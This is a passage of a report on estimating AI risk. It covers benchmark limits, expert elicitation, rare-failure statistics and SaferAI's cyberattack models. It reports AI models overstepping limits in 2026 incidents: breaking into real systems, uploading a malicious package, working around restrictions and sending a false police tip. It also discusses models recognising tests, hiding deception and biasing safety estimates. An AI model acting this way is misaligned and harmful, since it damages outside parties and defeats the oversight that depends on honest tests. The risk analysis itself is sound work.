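If poor training data appeared in 40 items, rejected applicants in ten, and both in eight, the formula would give a 20% probability of rejected applicants given poor training data (8/40). The probability of poor training data given rejected applicants would be 80% (8/10). Anyone copying these numbers into a Bayesian network would need to know which direction each one describes.

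Fumagalli and colleagues presented the model as a demonstration and acknowledged that biased news could undermine its results. The model is better suited to suggesting scenarios for an event tree than to supplying the frequencies.

### Why a benchmark score is not a probability of harm

Testers know how many attempts they made, so they can calculate how often an outcome occurs, which isn't possible from a news report that omits the number of attempts. Many analysts use scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models) as risk indicators, or indirect evidence for an input to a risk model.

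A score may not measure the quantity the analyst needs. Suppose the coding agent's monitor judges 1,000 commands, of which 100 are destructive, and gets 95% right. Its miss rate is 50% if all 50 mistakes are destructive commands that it let through, but zero if they are all false alarms.

The gap between the test and the real world is larger, and some of the best evidence of it comes from biology. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that access to AI also helped novices substantially with biology problems on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carried over to a laboratory.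 They gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. People with AI did get further through most of the intermediate steps. The AI models dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

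Even a precise result from this trial would supply only one conditional probability, the chance that a novice with a fully equipped laboratory completes the work. A risk model would also need estimates of how many people would try, whether they could get equipment and materials, and whether anyone would stop them.

Benchmark scores become less informative as AI models improve and the benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly all its tasks. Suppose analysts have estimated that an attacker has a 10% chance of success with a model that scores 50%, and a 20% chance with one that scores 90%. If two new models both score 99%, the analysts would have to give them about the same estimate, even if one is far more capable, because the benchmark lacks the tasks that would separate them. A near-perfect score is best read as a lower limit on capability.

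Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also worried that AI models may recognise when someone is testing them, and that developers may tune them to particular tests. They wanted tests designed for specific risk scenarios and saw promise in open-ended exercises, such as attacks on simulated computer networks.

### Small and noisy data sets

A company that designs its own test may be able to run only a few trials of the situations that matter most. Suppose it tries eight destructive commands in unfamiliar contexts and the monitor misses five. If the company initially treated every miss rate as equally likely, its posterior for the miss rate has a mean of 60% and a 90% interval from about 35% to 83%. With the other numbers in the Bayesian network unchanged, that interval corresponds to a permanent loss between once in 39 years and once in 19. If one of the recorded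 misses was actually a catch, correcting the count to four misses would lower the mean from 60% to 50%.

In *AI on Small and Noisy Data Is Ineffective for ICS Cyber Risk*, presented at the Winter Simulation Conference, Lemiesa, Pal and Siegel (2025) argued that industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids and factories, have too few reliable records of attacks to fill in a Bayesian network's probability tables. They added random errors to selected tables in a network of more than 20 nodes representing an attack on a small computer system, and repeated this 1,000 times for each method of choosing the tables. The resulting errors in the network's conclusions varied widely. Disturbing a node where several attack routes met produced about twice the range of error that disturbing two other nodes did.

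Lemiesa and colleagues concluded that even a little noise makes Bayesian estimates unreliable, but their experiment doesn't show how little noise is enough. One kind of random error they added had a standard deviation of 1, as wide as the entire probability scale, so the noise was not small unless they scaled it down first. They also tested only one small network.

Their other argument uses a formula for how many accurate samples are enough to learn a network's tables:

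$$\frac{288\,N^2\,2^K}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln^2\!\left(1+\frac{3N}{\varepsilon}\right)\ln\frac{1+3N/\varepsilon}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

*N* is the number of nodes, *K* the largest number of parents of any node, *ε* the allowed error and *δ* the allowed chance of exceeding it. The coding agent's network has four uncertain nodes with at most one parent each. For an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about 214 million samples. That many samples would guarantee this accuracy even in the worst case, but a few hundred tests would already give useful estimates of the miss rates. Lemiesa and colleagues agreed that far fewer samples are usually enough for familiar attacks, which experts know a lot about, and considered the shortage most serious for large networks and new kinds of attack.

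### Asking experts

When records and tests are insufficient, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert receives the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary without names, including the arguments for unusually high or low answers. The experts then revise their answers, repeating the process until their estimates stabilize. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. According to Lorenz and Fritz, three rounds usually take three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

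Murray and colleagues used a variant called the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It has two rounds and asks four questions about each quantity. For the monitor's miss rate, they would be:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

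Asking for the limits first discourages experts from settling on a number and then adding a token margin. After answering alone, they see one another's anonymous answers and discuss the evidence and any differences in how they understood the question. They then answer again in private and don't have to agree. The analyst combines these second answers, often by averaging them.

The fourth answer lets the analyst put everyone's ranges on the same footing. If *L*, *U* and *B* are an expert's lowest, highest and best values, *C* is the stated confidence and *S* is the confidence the analyst wants, the adjusted limits are

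$$L' = B - (B-L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U' = B + (U-B)\frac{S}{C}$$

Suppose an engineer's best guess is 20%, and the engineer is 60% confident that the true value is between 10% and 40%. Widening that range to 90% confidence gives 5% to 50%. This adjustment assumes that the ranges the engineer gives with 60% confidence contain the true value about 60% of the time, but many people are overconfident.

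The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to check. Experts also answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. Cooke's method then weights expert *i* by two scores:

$$w_i \propto \text{calibration}_i \times \text{information}_i$$

An expert's calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were accurate would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

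If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 questions, about two of the true answers should fall outside them. Suppose two true answers fall below a security engineer's ranges, one falls above, and the other 17 fall inside, with eight on one side of the engineer's medians and nine on the other. The engineer's calibration score is about 0.83. A consultant with five true answers in each of the four regions has ten outside the ranges and scores about 0.0001. Narrower ranges could not plausibly make up for the consultant's poor calibration, so the engineer's estimates would determine the result.

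The weights are useful only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real question. The company could ask about older monitors it has already tested, but nobody can write 20 similar questions about epidemics that people caused with the help of AI.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

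The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median forecast for that world was 1.25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaking and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

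Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. This makes the overall forecast of 0.3% difficult to use. If one person had given both medians, they could not have put the chance of AI passing the test above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This is only a rough check, since the medians may come from different people, but it suggests that the overall forecast relied on AI progressing more slowly than it did. The 1.5% was also a judgement, so the risk may not have actually risen to that level.

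Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. In a separate survey, 77 people predicted the results before they came out, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
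| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, came closest, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. The virologists' knowledge of the work apparently didn't help them predict how novices would fare.

The trial worked rather like one of Cooke's test questions, but it didn't test the epidemic forecasts. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the results, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, which the median alone doesn't show.

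### Language models as estimators

Expert panels are too slow and expensive for a risk model with thousands of inputs, so some analysts have tried replacing them with language models. Barrett and colleagues used language models to simulate experts for the cyberattack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and had one human specialist check for implausible values.

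Lorenz and Fritz ran a Delphi process in which an AI model played five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. To test the estimates against known answers, they hid an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents' rates.

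Most of this accuracy came from knowing the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and the benchmark, the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks. The panel's ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. An analyst who entered them in a Monte Carlo simulation as 90% ranges would understate the uncertainty.

Predicting a benchmark score is also easier than predicting harm. Lorenz and Fritz tested the harder task by repeating a 2025 study in which two human panels had estimated an attacker's chance of developing malware with AI help. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5 points, but the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6, so close agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. Both AI models gave median estimates of about 65 millimetres for how much melting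 ice sheets would raise sea levels by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human experts' 120.

Five simulated experts provide less independent evidence than five people. After the panel saw its feedback, estimates from different experts simulated by the same AI model differed by only 0.5 points on average, while estimates from the same expert simulated by different models differed by 4.4. Using several models is therefore better than simulating more experts with one model, although models from different developers often share errors too.

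Jackson and colleagues reviewed other attempts to get estimates from language models. Quarks and colleagues (2025) found that language models gave consistent and plausible estimates of cybersecurity risk, but had not shown that the estimates were accurate. AutoElicit, a method from Capstick and colleagues, uses a language model to write prior distributions for a statistical model, and experts can add what they know in ordinary language. Its developers tested it on well-defined tasks with outcomes to check against, such as classifying patients. Selby and colleagues also obtained informative priors, but these favoured situations common in the training data and varied from one AI model to another. Both faults would do the most damage in a prior for a rare kind of AI failure.

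Using AI to estimate the danger from AI can also be circular. A simulated expert may overlook the same failure as the system it is assessing, because both learned from similar text. Jackson and colleagues warned that more capable AI models might also recognise that they were taking part in a safety assessment and bias their answers. Good results on benchmark predictions would not rule this out, since an AI model could answer those honestly and still understate a risk that might delay its release. If an AI model estimates the monitor's miss rate at 5%, the company can check this by running the monitor on a few hundred destructive commands. It cannot test an estimate of the probability of an epidemic in this way, and comparing the estimate with human forecasts that differ by a factor of 200 would expose only a very large bias.

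## Estimating failures that have rarely or never happened

Many of the failures that worry AI risk analysts have never happened, so there are no cases to count. Suppose the developer of the coding agent gives a new version 10,000 test tasks and the agent issues no destructive commands. The observed failure rate is zero, but customers will use the agent 100 million times a year, so a fault too rare to appear in the tests could still occur thousands of times.

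### The rule of three

If the agent fails each task with probability *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3 in 10,000. For a system used 100 million times a year, that bound corresponds to 30,000 failures a year, though the true figure could be far lower, or even zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a year would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

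The rule also depends on the tests being independent. If the developer ran 100 different tasks 100 times each, it would have learned a lot about those 100 tasks but much less about any others. The bound for a new kind of task would be closer to 3 in 100.

### How the prior decides the estimate

An event tree needs a best estimate as well as an upper bound, and for that the analyst needs a prior. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, the mean of the posterior after *n* clean tests is

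$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

A uniform prior (*a* = *b* = 1) treats every failure probability as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior (*a* = *b* = 0.5) puts more weight near 0 and 1. Harold Jeffreys designed it to give consistent answers whether the analyst works with probabilities, odds or some other scale.

| Prior | Mean after 10,000 clean tests | Expected failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
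| Jeffreys | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Jeffreys plus a million imaginary clean tests | 1 in 2 million | 50 |

The first two priors are both attempts to express ignorance, yet one gives an estimate twice as high as the other. If the agent keeps passing, this ratio stays at about two however large *n* becomes, but observed failures would shrink it. If the agent had failed ten times in the 10,000 tests, the two estimates would differ by only 5%.

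The million imaginary tests in the last row might represent the analyst's confidence in earlier versions of the agent. They outweigh the real tests so heavily that the expected number of failures would be about 50 even if the developer had run no real tests.

### Very low failure rates in software

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing could not establish the failure rates that regulators and engineers wanted from critical software. In aviation, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not think this excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

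Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test a system to see a very rare failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

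They then considered two shortcuts. One is to fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers fix bugs, and extend it to predict later improvements. In an experiment they cited, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini described the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers first find the bugs that cause failures most often, and the rest can cause failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

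The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance of a joint failure in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Engineers would have to measure joint failures directly, which brings back the original problem. Knight and Leveson had also run 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict.

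Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' theorem. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the probability that a system with *t*₀ hours of failure-free running will survive another *t* hours is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours but only a 9% chance of another 10,000. For an observer to give even odds of a million failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, they would have to have been nearly that confident before the test began.

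The limit these arguments set varies between systems. Butler and Finelli noted that if a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 16 months of tests could show that it meets the aviation requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. Computers were by then fast enough to simulate very long tests, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment recognised every failure.

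Doubt about whether the tests are sound can limit how low the estimate can go. If there is a 1% chance that the coding agent's tests are badly flawed, and the agent would fail once in 1,000 tasks in that case, the overall failure probability is at least 1 in 100,000, no matter how many more of the same tests are run.

Safety standards have dealt with the problem awkwardly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard, recommends statistical testing of software while noting that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that it did not depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let analysts assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that required better protection needed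 a second, separate safety system.

### What driverless fleets have logged

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

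A larger fleet would reach RAND's target much faster. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, estimated that 10,000 cars would take six weeks and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported that Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. At the 2013 fatality rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would have fallen just short of RAND's target, and one death would have raised the target to about 435 million miles.

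Crashes that happen more often are much more informative. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Combined with the 82% reduction, this implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. If chance is the only source of uncertainty, the reduction is between 79% and 85%. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, Waymo listed a 94% reduction up to March 2026, or 47 fewer crashes. That implies about three crashes instead of 50, with a range of 82% to 99%.

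These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study also found a large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. As Quartz (2026) pointed out, the results apply to the pre-mapped urban roads where the cars drive.

Waymo collected nearly all this evidence by putting the cars on the road. A developer can learn about its coding agent in the same way if a typical failure means that one customer loses an afternoon's work. It can't responsibly learn this way about failures that might kill thousands of people, so analysts have looked for ways to learn more about them before the first one happens.

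### Near misses

The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after the Lewis review group urged it to study the early stages of possible accidents. Its analysts look for events at nuclear plants in which some of the barriers against core damage failed. They set the failure probability of the failed equipment to 1, keep the usual probabilities for everything else, and calculate the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC estimated the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

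The company that uses the coding agent could do the same. Suppose it logged 100 destructive commands in five years. Ten got past the permission check, and two of those also got past the monitor, but engineers restored the data both times. With no permanent losses in five years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/5, or 0.6 losses a year. The two near misses allow a better estimate. Commands got past both programs 0.4 times a year, and the backup fails 5% of the time, which makes 0.02 permanent losses a year. Allowing for chance in a count of two, the 90% interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.06, so its upper end is about a tenth of the rule-of-three bound.

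The improvement depends entirely on the 5%, which may be too low if it comes from routine drills.

Analysts can also count the same danger twice. Each of the eight commands that the monitor halted had a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss (20% × 5%). Adding these eight to the two that got past the monitor would raise the estimate from 0.02 to 0.036 losses a year, but the two misses already reflect how often the monitor fails. The company should count commands at one stage of the event tree and multiply by the probabilities of the later stages.

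Estimates based on precursors are hard to check, partly because a programme that prompts safety improvements will tend to make its own forecasts look too high. In a 1982 report for the NRC, Minarick and Kukielka used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, roughly 30 to 75 times Rasmussen's figure of one per 17,000 reactor-years. American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident, although even the lower estimate implies about seven. The estimate may have been too high, but the plants also became safer, partly because the NRC ordered many changes after Three Mile Island.

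### Breaking a rare event into commoner steps

Instead of waiting for a rare event, an analyst can sometimes measure the steps that lead to it. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, in reply to the RAND report. Seat belts and airbags prevent most crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars would still have them, so testers could measure crashes instead of deaths. By Bishop's reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would be enough to show that a driverless car crashed no more often than a human driver, and 100 cars could cover that distance in a year.

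The full calculation is

$$\text{death rate} = \text{crash rate} \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{crash})$$

Bishop's shortcut works if the second term is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's record allows a partial test, with serious injuries in place of deaths. Over 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) found 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. An analyst who knew only the first figure, and assumed that the same share of injury crashes would be serious, would have predicted an 82% reduction in both, and therefore three times as many serious crashes as actually occurred. This prediction overestimated the danger, but the same method could just as easily have underestimated it if the software had avoided minor crashes and occasionally driven into something at full speed.

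Splitting an event into steps reduces the number of tests needed only if the analyst assumes something about how the steps are related. If the permission check and the monitor each stop 100 out of 100 destructive commands, the rule of three gives each a miss rate of at most 3%. Multiplying these gives a joint miss rate of at most 0.09%, which would take over 3,000 clean tests of both barriers together to establish directly. But multiplying assumes that the barriers fail independently, and the result could be far too low if they share a cause of failure.

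### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone inputs

An AI model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that looks harmless in one test might cause a failure on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each test by estimating the prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and as people send more prompts, they reach some with even higher ones.

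The researchers converted each elicitation probability *p* to a score and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here *ψ*ₙ is the score that only one prompt in *n* reaches, and *a* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the line. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The analyst can extend the line to estimate the score of the worst prompt in 10,000 or 100,000, then convert that score back to a probability.

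The coding agent's developer might run each of 1,000 tasks several hundred times and find that one task in 100 has at least a 1% chance of producing a destructive command, and that the worst task has a 5% chance.

| Rarity of the task | Chance of a destructive command | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | Forecast |

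A developer who ran each task only once might well have seen no failures, and would have had nothing to extrapolate from.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results from much larger sets. They measured most errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. Their method fits a line to the highest scores, while the comparison method fits a bell curve to all of them.

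| Quantity forecast | Average error | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, so the others were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It did much better in a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, where its average error was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5.

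The researchers also tried to forecast whether AI models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. In the most important cases, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast for the worst instructions was off by an average of 14 percentage points, modestly better than the bell curve's 18. A model's answer to such a question may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

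None of the forecasts covered more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set. Going from 1,000 test tasks to 100 million uses would extend the line 100 times further. The method also assumes that test prompts come from the same population as real ones, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. Measuring small probabilities takes many answers to each prompt, though Jones and colleagues thought importance sampling might reduce the number. The method is most useful for finding out whether a behaviour absent from a small test is likely to appear soon after release.

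### Why a clean record is worth less for AI

A coding agent's record may stop applying when the developer replaces the AI model inside it. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence a new product should inherit from earlier ones. If all *n* previous products met a safety requirement and the observer starts with a uniform prior, the probability that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, leaving an 8% chance that the next product won't meet the requirement. They considered even this optimistic, because it treats the new product as a typical member of the same family. A minor update can reasonably inherit more of the old record than a new AI model can, but there is no agreed measure of how similar two versions are.

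People also use AI systems in ways that testers did not foresee. If 1% of the coding agent's real tasks were of a kind missing from the tests, and the agent failed at one in 100 of those, they would account for 10,000 failures in 100 million uses. Running the existing tests more times would not reveal any of these failures.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.) notes that language models can fail in ways that mask their errors. If the software that grades the tests overlooks half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests with no detected failures is 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

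An AI system may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. If the agent recognised 90% of the 10,000 tests and avoided destructive commands in those, only the other 1,000 would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the bound would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. The developer usually doesn't know what share the agent recognised, so can't make this correction confidently.

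Training can hide the failures an analyst is trying to estimate. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. It argues that training an AI model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive without getting caught, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. The essay doesn't measure how often this happens, but it gives analysts a reason to trust a clean result less when the developer used the same tests in training.

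### The incidents of 2026 as precursors

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

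Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Fortune*'s article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

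Anthropic called the impact of the October cases minimal, and an analyst could treat both groups as possible precursors of something worse. For the break-ins, the initiating event is a test with an accidental connection to the internet. The barriers are the AI model's caution, the defences of the outside system, and any person or program that might stop the attack before it does serious damage. The first two barriers failed in all four incidents. A precursor analysis would estimate how likely serious damage was after those failures, which depends on what the breached systems controlled and how much access the models gained.

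To turn the incidents into rates, an analyst would need several exposure figures.

| Rate | Exposure figure needed |
|---|---|
| Accidental connections per test | Total number of test runs |
| Break-ins per accidental connection | Number of connected runs in which the AI model could have reached a real system |
| Share of incidents that someone detects | Number of logs searched, and how often the search finds a known incident |
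| Unintended actions per session in ordinary use | Number of sessions with similar tools and permissions |

Without the number of connected runs, the range of possible break-in rates is enormous. Four break-ins in five connected runs would mean the models almost never stopped themselves, while four in 4,000 would mean they nearly always did. The analyst would also need separate figures for each AI model, since a newer one may be more careful or better at breaking in.

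Even with perfect exposure figures, four incidents would give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the incidents were independent, the 90% interval for the expected count would run from about 1.4 to 9.2, a factor of nearly seven. If a single misconfiguration led to all four, they count as only one failure of the barrier between the tests and the internet, and the interval runs from about 0.05 to 4.7, a factor of more than 90.

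An analyst also cannot infer a trend from the dates. The first disclosure gave developers a reason to search old logs, so an increase in reports could reflect more searching. Wider use can also increase the number of reports. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although its crash rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

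Analysts can draw some conclusions without estimating a failure rate. They should include a branch for an accidental connection in risk models of cybersecurity testing, and they can no longer assume that an AI model will stop when it sees signs that a target is real. If they have assumed that developers notice unintended actions within hours, they should allow for delays of months. Other developers had similar failures. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* describe break-ins that Meta and Google confirmed. Analysts should therefore be wary of treating different developers' safeguards as independent.

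The break-ins provide much less evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had given the models cybersecurity tasks and told them that nothing was real. The usual worry about tests is that an AI system will behave well whenever it suspects one, which would make the results too reassuring. The break-ins show that an AI system can also mistake real systems for a simulation and do damage during the test.

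Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. If no more break-ins occur in those evaluations, that will be evidence that the suspension works, but not that the models have become more careful, because they will have had no real systems to attack.

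## The three methods combined: models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so an analyst can start from a record of past attacks and ask how much AI would change it. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published nine risk models that do this, each for a different kind of attack. Murray and colleagues, who built them, calculated the average annual loss from each kind as

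$$L = N \times A \times P \times D$$

where *N* is the number of actors (people or groups) who carry out such attacks, *A* is how many attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *D* is the damage from a success. The first two together give the frequency of the initiating event, like the coding agent's 20 destructive commands a year.

The calculation uses all three methods. Tree logic breaks *P* into the steps of an attack. A Bayesian network connects each factor to an AI model's benchmark scores, and Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' uncertain estimates into a range for *L*. The work had six steps: choosing the scenarios, dividing each into factors, estimating the risk without AI, picking risk indicators, estimating how AI changes the factors, and simulating the total.

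### Choosing nine attacks

SaferAI began with lists of attackers, targets and methods of attack. The lists in Murray and colleagues' account of the methodology allow 560 combinations. The researchers favoured attacks that had often happened before. They dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and attacks in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. They graded the attackers on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation.

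| Level | Attackers | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Diverting invoice payments after a phishing email |
| 2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Extortion with stolen data; stealing and selling login details |
| 3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's servers with traffic; ransomware against small businesses; ransomware against large companies |
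| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions | Sabotage of a mid-sized electricity company; sabotage of a large one |
| 5 | A leading state's top cyber unit | Stealing weapons designs |

### Ransomware without AI

SaferAI's most fully documented scenario is ransomware against small businesses. Criminals encrypt a company's files, steal copies, and demand money to unlock the files and keep the copies private.

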